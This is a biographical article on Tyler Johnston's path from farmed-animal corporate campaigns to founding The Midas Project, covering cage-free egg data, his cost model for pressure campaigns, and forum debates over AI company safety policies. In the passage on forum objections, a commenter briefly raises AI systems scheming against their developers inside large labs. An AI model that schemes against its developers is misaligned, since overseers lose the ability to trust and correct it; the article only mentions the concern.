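# Tyler Johnston's career path to founding The Midas Project

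## Studies and work on farmed animal campaigns

Tyler Johnston is the founder and executive director of The Midas Project, a US nonprofit that monitors leading AI companies for transparency, privacy and ethical conduct. In 2025, The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* described him as its sole employee. He learned this kind of work in animal advocacy, and the show notes for the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)* mention "applying animal rights watchdog tactics to AI companies".

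At college, Johnston got involved in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find, through evidence and argument, which uses of a career or a donation do the most good. Its members debate mainly on a website called the EA Forum. A corporate campaign tries to make a named company adopt a specific change, first through private outreach and then, if that fails, through public pressure. In his EA Forum post *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Johnston says that such campaigns use public awareness and a company's reputation as "a lever to adjust corporate incentives".

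### From Harvard to The Humane League

Most of what is public about Johnston's early career comes from *Tyler Johnston on helping farmed animals*, an interview by the freelance writer Amber Dawn. She asked six effective altruists, including Johnston, how they had chosen their causes. Her list of Forum posts dates the interview's publication to 10 March 2023, but she spoke to him some months earlier, at the Prague Fall Season, a gathering in Prague for effective altruists and people with related interests. *Announcing the Prague Fall Season* offered residencies between September and November 2022, and Epistea, the organiser, later called 2022 the pilot year, so there was no earlier season. Johnston's comments on AI in the interview therefore reflect his views in autumn 2022, around or just before the release of ChatGPT.

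Johnston started college wanting to go into music, then moved to English literature and was interested in journalism for a while. He attended Harvard, according to his profile on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects. This fits with a comment he made on the EA Forum, where he wrote that he had taken a Harvard College award off his LinkedIn page because it supposedly marked the top 5% of students by grades, but about 30 to 40% of them tied for it. Johnston himself is the only source for these details. Neither the profile nor the interview gives a date for his degree, the internship he did as a student or the start of his first job, though he was already in that job by the time of the Prague conversation.

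As a student, Johnston worked many hours a week at a campus homeless shelter while also taking part in EA. Some EA friends asked whether those hours could do more good elsewhere. He told Amber Dawn that the shelter work was worth it as "self-signalling", because regular, direct service reminds a person what they are committed to. He worried that people who do only research or very long-term projects are more likely to drift from their values. His friends at the shelter and in campus organising objected to how EA spent money. They saw it going on flights to conferences and an office in an expensive city, while the shelter cherished small donations and spent them on clothing and hygiene products. Johnston recalled that he believed the EA case for spending but could not convince them of it.

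Johnston was interested in animals before he was interested in EA. In high school he read *I Am a Strange Loop*, a book on consciousness by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and came to think that animals have neural mechanisms much like those of humans and so may have similar experiences. At college he watched a documentary on factory farms, looked into the practices it showed, and concluded that they were standard in the industry. He then interned for a summer at the Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to meat, eggs and dairy, where he researched investment in alternative proteins. He learned a lot but was not sure the work suited him. His job at The Humane League, a US animal welfare charity, suited him better because it used his writing.

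### How a corporate campaign works

The Humane League began under the name Hugs for Puppies, with demonstrations on issues such as fur. It then turned to leaflets and recipes meant to persuade people to go vegan, and later to campaigns aimed at companies. According to Johnston, it made the move to companies because changing the minds of a dozen executives is far easier than changing those of ten million consumers.

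Johnston worked in communications on the team that dealt with companies directly. The team's contact at a company might be a chief executive, a regional supply manager or a chief sustainability officer, and he often found sustainability officers to be allies. These contacts asked narrow questions, such as what it would take to install one housing system rather than another, or whether the charity's standard improved welfare compared with the lower one from the National Chicken Council, the industry's trade body. Johnston wrote material to answer them, hoping to change minds before any public campaign began. He told Amber Dawn that a surprising number of companies did not oppose reform, and repeated a colleague's story of a fast food executive who cried on a call after learning how the company's birds lived.

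A campaign starts with that kind of outreach. The charity tells the company that a reform is available, that there is good evidence its customers want it, and that there are obvious ethical reasons for it. It keeps writing for a long time, and if the company still does nothing, it goes public with demonstrations, social media posts and opinion pieces in local newspapers. Once the bad publicity costs the company more than the reform would, the company has a financial reason to give way. The charity can then go to a competitor and point to what happened. It is cheaper for the competitor to reform at once than to go through a campaign of its own. Johnston says this is how a few fights produced commitments from hundreds of companies. The strategy only works if companies believe the threat, so campaigners take care to look relentless.

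Johnston later put the company's side of this as a rule. A target gives in when

estimated cost of withstanding the campaign ≥ estimated cost of meeting the demand.

He called the rule an oversimplification and a product of his experience rather than of any statistics, but he thought it explained most of the variation in which companies yield. Both sides of it are hard to measure. Cage-free eggs are also good marketing, which lowers the cost of agreeing, while a company that agrees may worry that activists will now see an easy target. Eggs suit the method because the bill for switching has a ceiling: a large food company can start buying cage-free eggs within weeks or months, and pays a low double-digit percentage more for a single ingredient. (He came to doubt that safety measures at AI companies have any such ceiling.)

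The wording of the demand matters too. He found that food companies will happily say they are committed to animal welfare but resist promising to meet a named standard that could open them up to liability. When campaigners wanted slower-growing breeds of chicken but did not yet know which were best, they had companies promise to use whatever breeds a certifier would approve once research at the University of Guelph was finished. In his experience, street protesters could be much vaguer without harm, as long as the request to the company was exact.

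Campaigners also praise companies. Johnston gives the example of Mercy for Animals, another charity, which publicly commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for a commitment on chickens raised for meat. He did not think the commitment had ended animal abuse in Popeyes' supply chain, and doubted that whoever wrote the statement thought so. The statement's purpose was to show Popeyes and its rivals that a company gets credit for moving ahead of the others, since a company that faces only further demands has little reason to act.

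### How much of the cage-free shift is due to campaigns

In the interview, Johnston said that the cage-free share of farmed birds had risen slowly from 3% to 5% before 2015 and then from 5% to 36%, and that people attribute this to corporate campaigns. The 36% figure is about right for US laying hens, but the 5% looks too low. The US Department of Agriculture's weekly *Egg Markets Overview* of 26 September 2025 put the share at 10.5% for the end of 2014, or 7.8% without organic flocks, which are also cage-free. The share rose sevenfold by Johnston's figures, but only a little over threefold by the department's.

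| Date | Cage-free hens (millions) | Share of US table-egg flock |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2014 | 33.2 | 10.5% |
| End of 2016 | 42.9 | 13.4% |
| End of 2018 | 59.9 | 17.8% |
| End of 2020 | 91.7 | 28.0% |
| End of 2022 | 106.2 | 34.1% |
| September 2025 | 136.6 | 45.3% |
| Mid-2026 | 148.8 | about 48% |

The 48% in the last row is the cage-free count from USDA's monthly report of 1 July (USDA 2026) divided by the 312 million table-egg hens in USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026). The Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics* also gives 48% for May 2026. In 2025 bird flu killed a larger fraction of the non-organic cage-free flock (14.6%) than of the caged flock (11.8%), so it does not explain the recent jump in the cage-free share.

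The main rival explanation is state law. California voters passed Proposition 2 in 2008, which effectively banned battery cages on farms in the state, and the stricter Proposition 12 in 2018, which also covers eggs brought in from other states. Poultry Times lists ten states with cage-free laws, including Massachusetts, Michigan and Washington. Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production*, which reports on a study by the agriculture department's economists, credits both the laws and the purchasing policies of retailers, caterers and food manufacturers. It also says that bans on selling non-compliant eggs would cover nearly 25% of the US population by 2026.

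That last number allows a rough estimate of how much of the rise in cage-free housing the sales bans explain. If people in the states with bans eat about as many eggs as other Americans, the bans require at most a quarter of the national flock to be cage-free. The actual share is 48%, about 37 points above the 2014 level, so the bans' requirements don't explain at least 12 points, or about a third, of the rise. Company pledges are the obvious explanation for the remainder, though some shoppers will have chosen cage-free eggs unprompted, and farmers who rebuild barns for California may sell the surplus elsewhere. The pledges could also be responsible for much more than a third, because many eggs sold in California go to companies that might have switched without the law.

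The share rose by 7 points in the four years to the end of 2018, mostly before Proposition 12 had passed, which is some evidence that the pledges had an effect. It rose by 16 points in the next four years, but farmers were then preparing both for new laws and for the 2025 deadlines that several food companies had set themselves, and the national totals cannot separate the two effects.

The campaigners also worked on the laws. In Animal Charity Evaluators' *Conversation with David Coman-Hidy and Andrea Gunn of The Humane League*, from July 2019, Coman-Hidy, then the charity's president, called Proposition 12 probably the biggest US achievement that it had been part of, in coalition with other groups. The Humane League can therefore claim some credit for the laws as well, but this does not show that pressure on companies works, which is the method Johnston would carry over to AI.

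Companies can also drop their pledges. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) carried a Humane League release that rates food manufacturers on their promises. It lists Hershey, Danone and Campbell's as having reached 100% cage-free, and Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods as having removed their policies and missed a 2025 deadline. The Humane League campaigns against companies it rates, but anyone can easily check whether a policy is missing. Laws bind every company, but a court or Congress can undo them. The Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12 in 2023 by only five votes to four, and Johnston worried that the EATS Act, a bill in Congress, would "basically nullify" state measures of this kind.

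Johnston was wary of The Humane League's numbers. The charity had published a cost of $2.63 per hen, which he understood to be its US spending on cage-free campaigns in 2022 divided by the number of hens in the supply chains of the companies it had persuaded that year. He objected that the meaning of "persuaded" was unclear and that the figure left out the hens that would later replace those counted. He argued that a campaign's real effect is the number of years by which it brings forward a change that might have come anyway. Nobody knows that number for cage-free eggs, so the 48% is an upper limit on the combined effect of campaigns and laws.

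He had no such doubts about whether the reform was worth winning. Some activists call cage-free farming a scam because the hens are still farmed and slaughtered. In his experience, such attacks only reinforced the belief that the change was meaningless, even though the evidence showed that it cut the hours hens spend suffering by nearly 50%.

### Johnston's view of AI in 2022

Amber Dawn asked Johnston whether he prioritized animal welfare over other effective altruism causes, and he said it depended on the decision. If he suddenly became a grantmaker, he would fund many causes, with "probably a plurality" of the money going to AI risk and longtermism, the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in what people do now. He would still choose animal welfare for his own work because he cared more about animals and his skills were more useful there. He expected to stay in the field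 unless his values changed radically.

Johnston's reasons were partly philosophical, as he leaned towards an ethics that puts avoiding suffering first. He thought it plainly bad to create beings whose lives would be mostly pain, but closer to neutral to create beings whose lives would be mostly pleasure, which made securing a vast future population less appealing to him. He also preferred causes that people outside EA already sympathise with, and cited a survey in which 49% of Americans said they would vote to ban factory farming. Later, in a discussion of polls on pausing AI, he used a similar figure to make nearly the opposite point, that agreeing with an idea in a poll is different from actively supporting a specific policy.

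The rest of his reasoning was about communication. Animal advocacy was a big movement that needed all the good communicators it could get. Most of his colleagues in it were not effective altruists, so it helped that he could move between the two groups. Work on the long-term future was mostly research. A few authors, such as the philosophers Will MacAskill and Toby Ord, were already presenting its arguments in books, and he suspected that a handful of people like them accounted for most of the impact communicators could have there. He was unsure whether a public campaign on AI risk, with people sharing social media posts about its importance, would be useful. "I don't know if we're ready for that," he said.

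## Leaving The Humane League to work on AI

Johnston left animal welfare within a year of telling Amber Dawn that he expected to stay in the field. He wrote in an EA Forum comment on 18 August 2023 that he had "recently stepped away from working on corporate campaigns at The Humane League" to explore similar campaigns for AI safety.

He was replying to *Corporate campaigns work* (Harris, 2023), which had been posted less than six hours earlier. In it, Jamie Harris argued that pressure on companies had worked for farmed animals and in other movements. Opponents of the death penalty had disrupted the supply of lethal injection drugs, and campaigners had probably hurried Starbucks into Fair Trade coffee. AI safety had research institutes such as GovAI and small protest groups such as PauseAI, but Harris thought it lacked an equivalent of The Humane League, with permanent staff who keep up pressure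 on particular companies. Because AI safety had money but few campaigners, and animal groups had the reverse, Harris suggested that AI organisations pay to borrow campaigners from them.

Johnston agreed that this was a big gap and asked anyone else interested in filling it to get in touch.

### Why he changed course

In the comment, Johnston dated his departure only as "recently" and didn't say what changed his mind. He doesn't appear to have discussed it at length in two later interviews either. The Future of Life Institute published one on 27 November 2025, and Robert Wright (2026) recorded the other, *The AI Lobby's Dirty Tricks (Robert Wright & Tyler Johnston)*, on 9 June 2026. The published topic lists for both begin with The Midas Project and don't include his change of career.

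In 2022, Johnston already favoured AI risk as a cause for donors, but he worked on animal welfare instead, partly because he doubted that AI risk was ready for a public campaign. If he later decided that it was ready, he could have moved to AI without much change in his values.

Some evidence suggests that he did come to think so. After polls began to show majority support for a pause in AI development, Johnston defended public advocacy against a forum user who had described how it might go wrong. He replied that technical research could go wrong too, by moving too slowly or by drawing talented people into making AI more powerful. He said advocacy might instead follow the example of the environmental movement, which he credited with building broad coalitions and moving hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology. He thought the public support that mattered was still missing, because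 people can agree with a pollster without letting the issue decide their vote. But he now treated this as something for campaigners to work on, whereas in 2022 he had treated it more as a reason to wait.

### The cost of giving in

Most of the August comment is about Johnston's doubt about whether campaigns would work on AI companies. By his rule, a company gives in once it expects a campaign to cost it at least as much as meeting the demand would. He worried that Harris's successes came from industries where a campaign could plausibly cost that much, and that AI was not one of them.

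Cage-free eggs are the easy case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restaurant chain spends $20 million a year on eggs and that cage-free eggs cost 15% more. Switching would cost it $3 million a year, so it switches if it expects a campaign to cost it $5 million a year in lost customers and managers' time. The campaigners can also estimate how much pressure they need, because even if the premium doubled, switching would cost the chain only $6 million a year.

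For AI, Johnston wrote, "it's not clear to me that the costs are bounded at all". His example was Google, which had more than 90% of the web search market and still went into "code red" when Microsoft added a chatbot to its much smaller search engine, Bing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that campaigners ask an AI company to hold back a new model for six months of outside testing. The company values leading the market at $200 billion and believes the delay would add 5 percentage points to its risk of losing that lead, so conceding would cost it an expected $10 billion. A campaign that does $50 million of damage would have to do 200 times as much to match that cost, or 2,000 times as much if the company came to value the lead at $2 trillion. Johnston suspected that something similar explains why years of bad publicity have done little to slow the oil industry.

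Harris answered that the race also gives campaigners leverage, because if falling a few months behind does a company so much harm, anything that might delay it that long is a serious threat. On 5 September Johnston replied that he was now much less certain of his argument and that Harris's point seemed obvious in hindsight.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the campaign leads a few key researchers to quit, adding 1 percentage point to the company's risk of losing the lead. The campaign now costs the company $2 billion instead of $50 million. The company still holds out, since the safeguard would cost it $10 billion. But the value of the market no longer affects the decision, because it multiplies both costs. The company gives in if the campaign endangers its lead at least as much as the safeguard would. A campaign can therefore succeed even when the market is enormously valuable.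 The difficulty is finding pressure that threatens the company's lead, which ordinary bad press may not do.

### Staff, investors and regulators

Johnston's rule can include these groups, since he counted employee satisfaction, relations with business partners and future regulation among the ways a campaign can cost a company money. Staff may matter more in AI than in food, because AI companies compete for a fairly small pool of researchers. One commenter, Greg Colbourn, thought campaigners could also appeal to employees' wish to survive, since a disaster would kill them and their families too. But he did not expect companies to stop without regulation and international treaties.

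Another commenter, Zachary Brown, was already trying to organise investors to press AI labs and chipmakers for safety, but shareholders who bought into a company because it might win the AI race have reason to resist a delay. Harris suggested targeting companies with a lot to lose outside AI. Harris had found evidence in the history of the US anti-abortion movement that boycotting everything one company sells may disrupt supply more than boycotting one product across all companies. Microsoft might therefore be easier to hurt over its chatbot than OpenAI, which sells little else.

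The main drawback of adopting a safeguard is that a company that does so alone may fall behind its competitors. If regulators require every competitor to adopt it, that disadvantage disappears, leaving only the expense of the tests and the delay. A campaign that makes such a law more likely could therefore achieve more than one that wins a promise from a single company.

Johnston later added that the race does not always favour recklessness, because a company could lose investment, staff and regulators' patience after a serious accident, just when it most needs them. He had not heard a good argument for whether this effect or the pressure to be reckless was stronger. He also thought many people at the leading companies were sincerely worried about the risks, which a rule about money does not account for.

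The rule also leaves out retaliation. Johnston has written that people who campaign for farmed animals face threats of defamation suits "all the time", and that such threats can silence true statements because defending a suit is so expensive. A company that can frighten its critics at little cost has an option besides enduring a campaign or giving in.

The rule predicts that companies will quickly agree to demands that cost them little, perhaps without any campaign. Harris recalled, but could not check, that The Humane League's UK branch won about 50 commitments in its first year with one employee, mostly by asking. Johnston accepted the implication for AI, writing in a footnote that his worry assumed meaningful safeguards were costly and that, if they weren't, friendly cooperation would hopefully be enough. On this view, pressure is most useful for demands that a company would rather refuse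 but can afford to meet. Publishing a safety document might seem to cost too little to require pressure, but the commitments in it can be very expensive, and a company can keep that cost down by making them vague.

### Safety policies and vague promises

A voluntary safety policy is a document in which an AI company says how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a company might say it will check whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon and, if so, hold the model back until it has added protections. Companies write these policies themselves and can usually change them. Some call the document a responsible scaling policy, or RSP. Anthropic published an early one in September 2023, a month after Johnston's comment.

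Johnston later gave several reasons why such promises may still constrain companies. A company that drops one looks hypocritical to regulators, staff and partners. Large organisations find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures once they exist. If the company used the policy to win customers or investors, it might also face claims that it deceived them, though he had no examples of this and asked readers to treat the point with caution. However, accusations of hypocrisy or deception only hold up if the policy is specific enough for an outsider to show that the company broke it.

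Johnston already had this concern in August 2023, when he wrote that campaigners need to know what outside audits are, who carries them out and which models they cover before they can demand them. He gathered from conversations with people in AI policy that all of this was still being worked out. He feared that AI companies would meanwhile offer something like a food company's statement that it cares about animals, and he considered their recent commitments with the White House an example.

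Harris thought campaigners should watch out for the lack of detail, but did not think it made campaigns less promising. Johnston agreed that they should watch out for it, but thought it also made campaigns less promising. He compared the problem to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people need time to learn how to control a technology, but that the technology becomes harder to control over time. Ben Stevenson, an animal welfare researcher who had also taken part in AI protests, wanted demands that companies could not satisfy on paper alone. He added that campaigners should not dismiss every promise about AI's present-day harms as a distraction, because they would need allies among the people who work on those harms.

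Johnston modeled his proposed remedy on food companies' promises to use whichever slower-growing chicken breeds a certifier later approved. He wanted AI companies to promise to put all future models through tests approved by a trusted body and publish the results, even though many of the details had yet to be worked out.

Harris asked whether the certifier could be the Alignment Research Center or Apollo Research, two nonprofits that were developing tests for dangerous abilities. Johnston thought they were more like Cooks Venture, a company that bred slower-growing chickens. A food company would not want to promise to buy one breeder's birds forever, and activists would not want it to either, since the breeder's standards might slip. He thought the certifier had to be separate from whoever designed the tests, highly trusted, and largely free of conflicts of interest. He pictured a nonprofit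 or a government committee, but admitted he didn't know the field well enough to be confident that it would help.

The comparison has a weakness that follows from his own cost argument. A restaurant chain that commits to an unspecified breed of chicken can roughly estimate the extra cost. An AI company that commits to unspecified tests could face a week's work or a year's delay, so it has more reason to refuse, or to insist on a certifier it expects to be lenient.

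### The essay on campaign incentives

In his September reply, Johnston said he hoped to think more rigorously about why corporate campaigns work. After what he called a few months of thinking about these campaigns, he wrote a short essay, *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, probably in late 2023. He warned that a campaign can easily push a company "to do more to look better, rather than doing more to be better".

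His example was a campaign against RSPs that had begun running advertisements quoting AI company leaders who admitted that things could go catastrophically wrong. He could see the appeal, since most people would be astonished to learn what some AI researchers believe. But he thought it was good that the leaders said such things, because it encouraged legislators and the public to take the danger seriously. He also thought it was good for companies to publish safety policies, even inadequate ones. If campaigners use admissions and partial policies against companies, chief executives learn to keep quiet, and companies learn that publishing a policy brings more trouble than having none. The attacks also direct the public's anger at the companies that talk about the danger rather than those that ignore it.

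Johnston gave the example of Mercy for Animals praising Popeyes. He said he might have felt it was right to demand more, but doing so would have signaled to other restaurant chains that they could expect punishment even if they made progress.

One commenter objected that the advertisements might be fair, because the public is entitled to ask why a company's leaders are building a product that they think has a real chance of causing a catastrophe. Johnston agreed that people should know, but thought this campaign was meant to punish one company for its safety policy. He compared the situation to a repeated game, in which a player should cooperate when the other side cooperates and retaliate only when it doesn't. The commenter, who was closer to Johnston's view than to the campaign's, replied that the campaigners believed the companies were already failing to cooperate, because they kept building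 larger models that they knew might be deadly.

The analogy can't settle that disagreement because the two sides are judging different acts. The company cooperated by publishing a policy and deserves some credit for that, but the policy may be little more than an excuse for building the next model.

A second commenter doubted that there could be too much pressure. The commenter argued that belligerent activists often make moderate ones look reasonable, and that AI leaders would keep talking because silence would leave the debate to others. One group could praise the leaders while another attacked them. Johnston accepted that extreme protest about an issue in general can help moderate reforms, which researchers call the radical flank effect. Elsewhere he noted that the evidence for this effect is mixed, though he thought it leaned in favour. He did not think the effect extended to attacks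 on the moderate reform itself, and gave the example of activists who called cage-free farming a scam. The commenter withdrew the objection and agreed that it was better to praise a small improvement, or say nothing, and then push harder. Johnston did not answer the prediction that AI leaders would keep talking anyway. If it is right, the advertisements would do less harm than he feared.

Johnston's own warning about companies that work on looking better can also be used to argue against praising weak policies at all. If a vague policy earns as much praise as a strict one, a company that follows his cost rule will write the vague one. It can then cite the praise to legislators as evidence that no law is needed. Praising Popeyes made sense if campaigners could later check whether the chain had kept its word, but they can't check whether a company has kept to a safety policy with no clear thresholds.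 Johnston had made much the same complaint about vague promises in August.

Campaigners can hold both positions by praising the parts of a policy that commit the company to something and criticising the parts that don't. The essay doesn't propose this. Johnston wrote that he wasn't sure what to do about companies that make progress but not enough, and suggested "a careful balance of carrots and sticks". His later Seoul Tracker, which grades each company's policy separately, is one way to attempt that balance.

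## Founding The Midas Project in 2024

Johnston founded The Midas Project in early 2024, according to its website, which gives no date of incorporation. He introduced it on the EA Forum on 13 June 2024, in *Announcing The Midas Project* (Johnston, 2024), as an organisation that would use public advocacy to push AI companies towards stronger self-governance. It is named after the mythical king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found he could not touch food or his family. The AI researcher Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both used the story to warn against giving a powerful system a badly specified goal.

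### The argument for public pressure

In the launch post, Johnston described the risks of AI as partly a market failure, in which a race between companies forced even the most safety-minded to cut corners. He thought most people already considered AI risky and wanted the industry to slow down, so customers could in principle have punished companies for this. But that belief had little to do with their everyday experience of AI products, and they had no obvious way to express it collectively through what they bought.

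Governments usually correct market failures by regulating, and Johnston called regulation the most promising solution for AI too. But it was coming too slowly, and even a faster government would have struggled to choose requirements, because the field was too young for anyone to say which safeguards would be most useful. That left companies to choose their own safeguards. Ideally they would have competed for public trust by outdoing one another on safety, but Johnston did not think the incentives clearly encouraged this yet. He proposed to change the incentives as campaigners had done with cage-free eggs, by linking a particular company to a practice that people already disliked. Activists would single out the least responsible AI companies and call on them to catch up with the industry standard.

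This plan would raise the minimum standard but would not by itself start a race to the top. Leading companies would have no new reason to improve unless they expected to be targeted next or to win customers by staying ahead. Food companies did expect to be targeted next, because The Humane League had already won campaigns against their competitors. A new group with one full-time employee could not yet pose that threat.

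Johnston cited the movements against nuclear power and genetically modified crops as evidence that public advocacy can overcome large financial incentives. He believed they had played a major role in preventing the widespread adoption of both technologies. In a footnote, he wrote that the protests probably went much further than was good for society, and asked whether the AI safety community was making the same mistake. He thought not, mostly because he considered AI unprecedented and uniquely dangerous, but added, "We'll see if history vindicates this."

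If the examples are sound, they partly answer his 2023 worry that AI companies have too much at stake to give in. The GM example fits Europe better than the United States, where farmers now grow GM varieties on more than 90% of their maize and soybean land. In Europe, opponents won partly because governments restricted the crops. Both movements also wanted to stop a technology, so their success is weak evidence that campaigners can get companies to handle one more carefully.

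Johnston thought that other AI activists tended either to dismiss companies' safety policies as "safety washing" or to make all-or-nothing demands such as a global moratorium. He valued much of this work but saw room for smaller, targeted demands. He was also part of the push for a moratorium, as "a proud volunteer and board member for PauseAI".

The board was probably that of PauseAI US, which registered in California on 24 January 2024. The US group's first tax return, on the nonprofit data site Siviq, names Johnston as unpaid treasurer and one of five board members, while PauseAI's *Legal information* lists three other people as the board of its Dutch foundation. An undated list of PauseAI's teams also names Johnston as leader of a "Corporate Campaign" team.

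Wanting a moratorium is consistent with wanting companies to adopt safeguards until governments act, but holding both positions may have made Johnston's offer to companies less convincing. A company that looked him up might have doubted that any safety policy would satisfy him, even though The Midas Project's website lists "a pro-technology attitude" among its central values.

### The campaign against Cognition

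The first target was Cognition, a startup founded in late 2023 that had already raised hundreds of millions of dollars at a $2 billion valuation. Its product, Devin, is a coding agent, an AI system that can browse the web and write and run code largely on its own. Johnston argued that such agents carry unique risks, some speculative and some already present, so testing for them before release was "the bare minimum". He acknowledged reports that Cognition's marketing had been misleading, but thought informed observers still considered Devin very capable and high-risk.

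The Midas Project began with private outreach, as the animal groups do. When Cognition did not answer its emails, the project publicly called for an "industry-standard evaluation-based safety policy". Supporters could sign a petition, post on social media, or email and call specific people.

The industry standard was very new. Only a month earlier, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies had promised to publish safety policies of this kind by February 2025. Cognition was behind the leaders partly because it had not made that promise. Still, choosing a company with no safety policy fit Johnston's earlier warning against punishing companies for having imperfect ones.

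The launch post was less specific about what would count as success. Johnston did not say which abilities Cognition should test for, which results should stop a release, or who should check the work, although he had raised similar questions in 2023. Anyone could see whether Cognition had published a policy, but it would have been harder to argue that a weak policy failed to meet the demand.

Cognition published its first acceptable use policy on 4 September 2024, about twelve weeks after the launch, according to the changelog in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). The January 2026 version bars customers from using Cognition's products for malware, phishing or spyware, lets the company suspend those who do, and encourages customers to have people review the code. It does not commit Cognition to testing its own products for dangerous abilities.

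Johnston considered the policy a response to the campaign, but not a strong enough one. His account is the only evidence that the campaign prompted it. The policy is part of Cognition's terms of service, and a growing software company has ordinary legal reasons to publish such rules. If the campaign did prompt it, the result fits what his cost rule predicts when pressure is weak, since the policy required very little of Cognition and put most of the obligations on its customers.

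### Objections from forum users

The forum's response was mostly friendly, but several commenters questioned the plan. One could not tell from the website who was on the team, who supported the group or whether it was a nonprofit, and wrote that, as far as a visitor could tell, the group could be a competitor of the company it was attacking.

Johnston replied that he was the founder and executive director, which was why he had posted under his own name, and that nonprofits must file details of their funding and leadership every year. He said campaigning groups such as Greenpeace generally had no team page either, and that he wanted to protect contributors because the work could make powerful enemies. He was more open to a page about the group's leaders, once it had more of them. The response was that Greenpeace and the others were large, long-established organisations, that hostile people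 could identify the team within a minute anyway, and that a group hoping to influence policymakers needed to be open about its people and money. Johnston did not reply.

The filings also reveal less than his answer suggested, because US charities can usually withhold donors' names from the public version. On its current donation page, The Midas Project addresses the suspicion about competitors more directly by ruling out direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors and from their leaders.

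Another commenter asked why the group had not targeted the companies that train foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. As the commenter understood it, Cognition took other companies' models and added a little extra training or scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. The commenter thought that much of the danger from AI systems that scheme against their developers would arise inside the large companies, as they used their own models for AI research, and that firms like Cognition would probably be bought or fade away once those companies built their own coding agents. The commenter was also unsure whether faster progress on scaffolding was bad for safety.

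Johnston largely agreed that foundation model developers mattered more, and admitted he hadn't thought much about the point on scaffolding. He chose Cognition because he expected the resources needed to win a campaign to grow with the target's size, and he did not plan to let up before winning. Cognition made a high-risk product, was far behind on safety and was "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this". Animal groups had started with local restaurants that served foie gras and worked up to McDonald's. Johnston recognised that AI left less time for such a gradual approach, and he wanted to grow quickly.

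Cognition has not faded or been bought so far. According to its *More Devins in More Places* (2026), it raised more than $1 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $26 billion, thirteen times the figure in Johnston's post. But Johnston's guess was no better, because Cognition could ignore most of what he asked for. The commenter's main point also still holds despite Cognition's growth, since the large developers still train the most powerful models and use them internally before anyone else can.

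A third commenter thought animal campaigns had only worked on companies that sell to consumers, whereas a coding agent is mainly a product for businesses. The commenter said AI companies probably cared less about their public image than about losing staff or facing regulation, and suggested focusing more on employees, policymakers and investors.

Johnston welcomed the advice about employees but disputed the claim about businesses. He said the animal groups' greatest success had been with food service companies, which run canteens for institutions such as hospitals and universities. These companies have a few very large customers, so losing one multi-million-dollar contract is a serious threat. The commenter replied that this made the hospital or university the real target. Johnston thought the target was whichever institution could end the campaign by meeting its demands. He added that the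 tracking site Chicken Watch listed 586 commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors, some of which clearly sold to other businesses, and the commenter conceded.

The concession was fair about food, but Johnston's explanation depends on the customers' own clients caring about the issue. A university worries about its supplier's hens because its students do. The companies that buy Devin use it to write software, and their customers may never learn which coding agent they used, let alone whether its maker tested it for dangerous abilities.

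### Money and results by the end of 2024

In late 2024 Johnston wrote on The Midas Project's Manifund page that the group had run since the summer on less than $25,000 and volunteer help. He was still its only full-time employee. Besides the Cognition campaign, it had co-led a petition against OpenAI over what he called the slow abandonment of its original mission, signed on to a campaign about political deepfakes, and built a tool for monitoring changes in AI safety. Its online platform for activists had around 60 users.

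The Midas Project's largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on donations. Twelve people assessed applications in three tracks in the 2024 round, and Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that the whole grant came from the main track. Johnston had asked for $150,000 in that round, about five times what he received, and was now trying to raise the remaining $119,000.

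He had received no explanation for this, but the fund also published suggestions for other donors, based on how its advisers would have spent a larger budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024) lists nothing further for The Midas Project if the advisers had $5 million more to give, and an extra $40,000 if they had $10 million more. They evidently thought the group worth some support but preferred to give most additional money to others.

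Funders had told Johnston that institutions found it hard to support adversarial work like The Midas Project's because of the legal and reputational risk. The group had also only just received tax-exempt status as a charity, which most large philanthropic funders require. He had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for roughly a year at the current scale. Another $30,000 would pay for a second full-time employee, ideally a co-founder. After that, he wanted to hire a campaigner and pay for professional work on the website.

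Johnston wrote that the group had no strong record on its main goal, getting AI companies to make important changes to how they govern themselves and test for risks. He said this was probably the strongest argument against funding it, along with the danger that its campaigns would polarise AI companies' staff and put them off safety. In its favour, he said the method had worked in other movements, he had experience with it, and almost nobody else was using it against catastrophic risks from AI. He mentioned Control AI, another advocacy group, but thought it was making strategic mistakes that pushed companies' incentives the wrong way.

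Johnston explained the weak record by saying that companies would not take the threat to their reputation seriously until a campaign group reached a critical mass. This is hard to test, because a group that was too small and a group whose method does not work on AI companies would both have little to show. He did not say how large the group would need to be, but he accepted that it could not use this explanation forever. Without signs of clear impact, he would consider closing it or moving to related issues or strategies, and he might prefer closing it to keeping it at its current size indefinitely.

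He made a similar case for the group around the same time in the EA Forum's donation election, in which users ranked charities to decide how to divide a fund. Johnston put The Midas Project first on the ballot he posted. He thought voters would undervalue it because few of them knew it and most of its value was speculative, though he did not claim it had a stronger record than many of the others. He admitted that this felt "a bit icky/full of hubris", and suggested that voters also pick one or two groups they had never heard of, research them and rank them.

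Johnston ranked PauseAI eighth. Four of the ten places went to animal charities: the EA Animal Welfare Fund, the Shrimp Welfare Project, Legal Impact for Chickens and the Wild Animal Initiative. He ranked the EA Animal Welfare Fund second, above every AI organisation except his own, more than a year after he left The Humane League.

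## Work as executive director in 2025 and 2026

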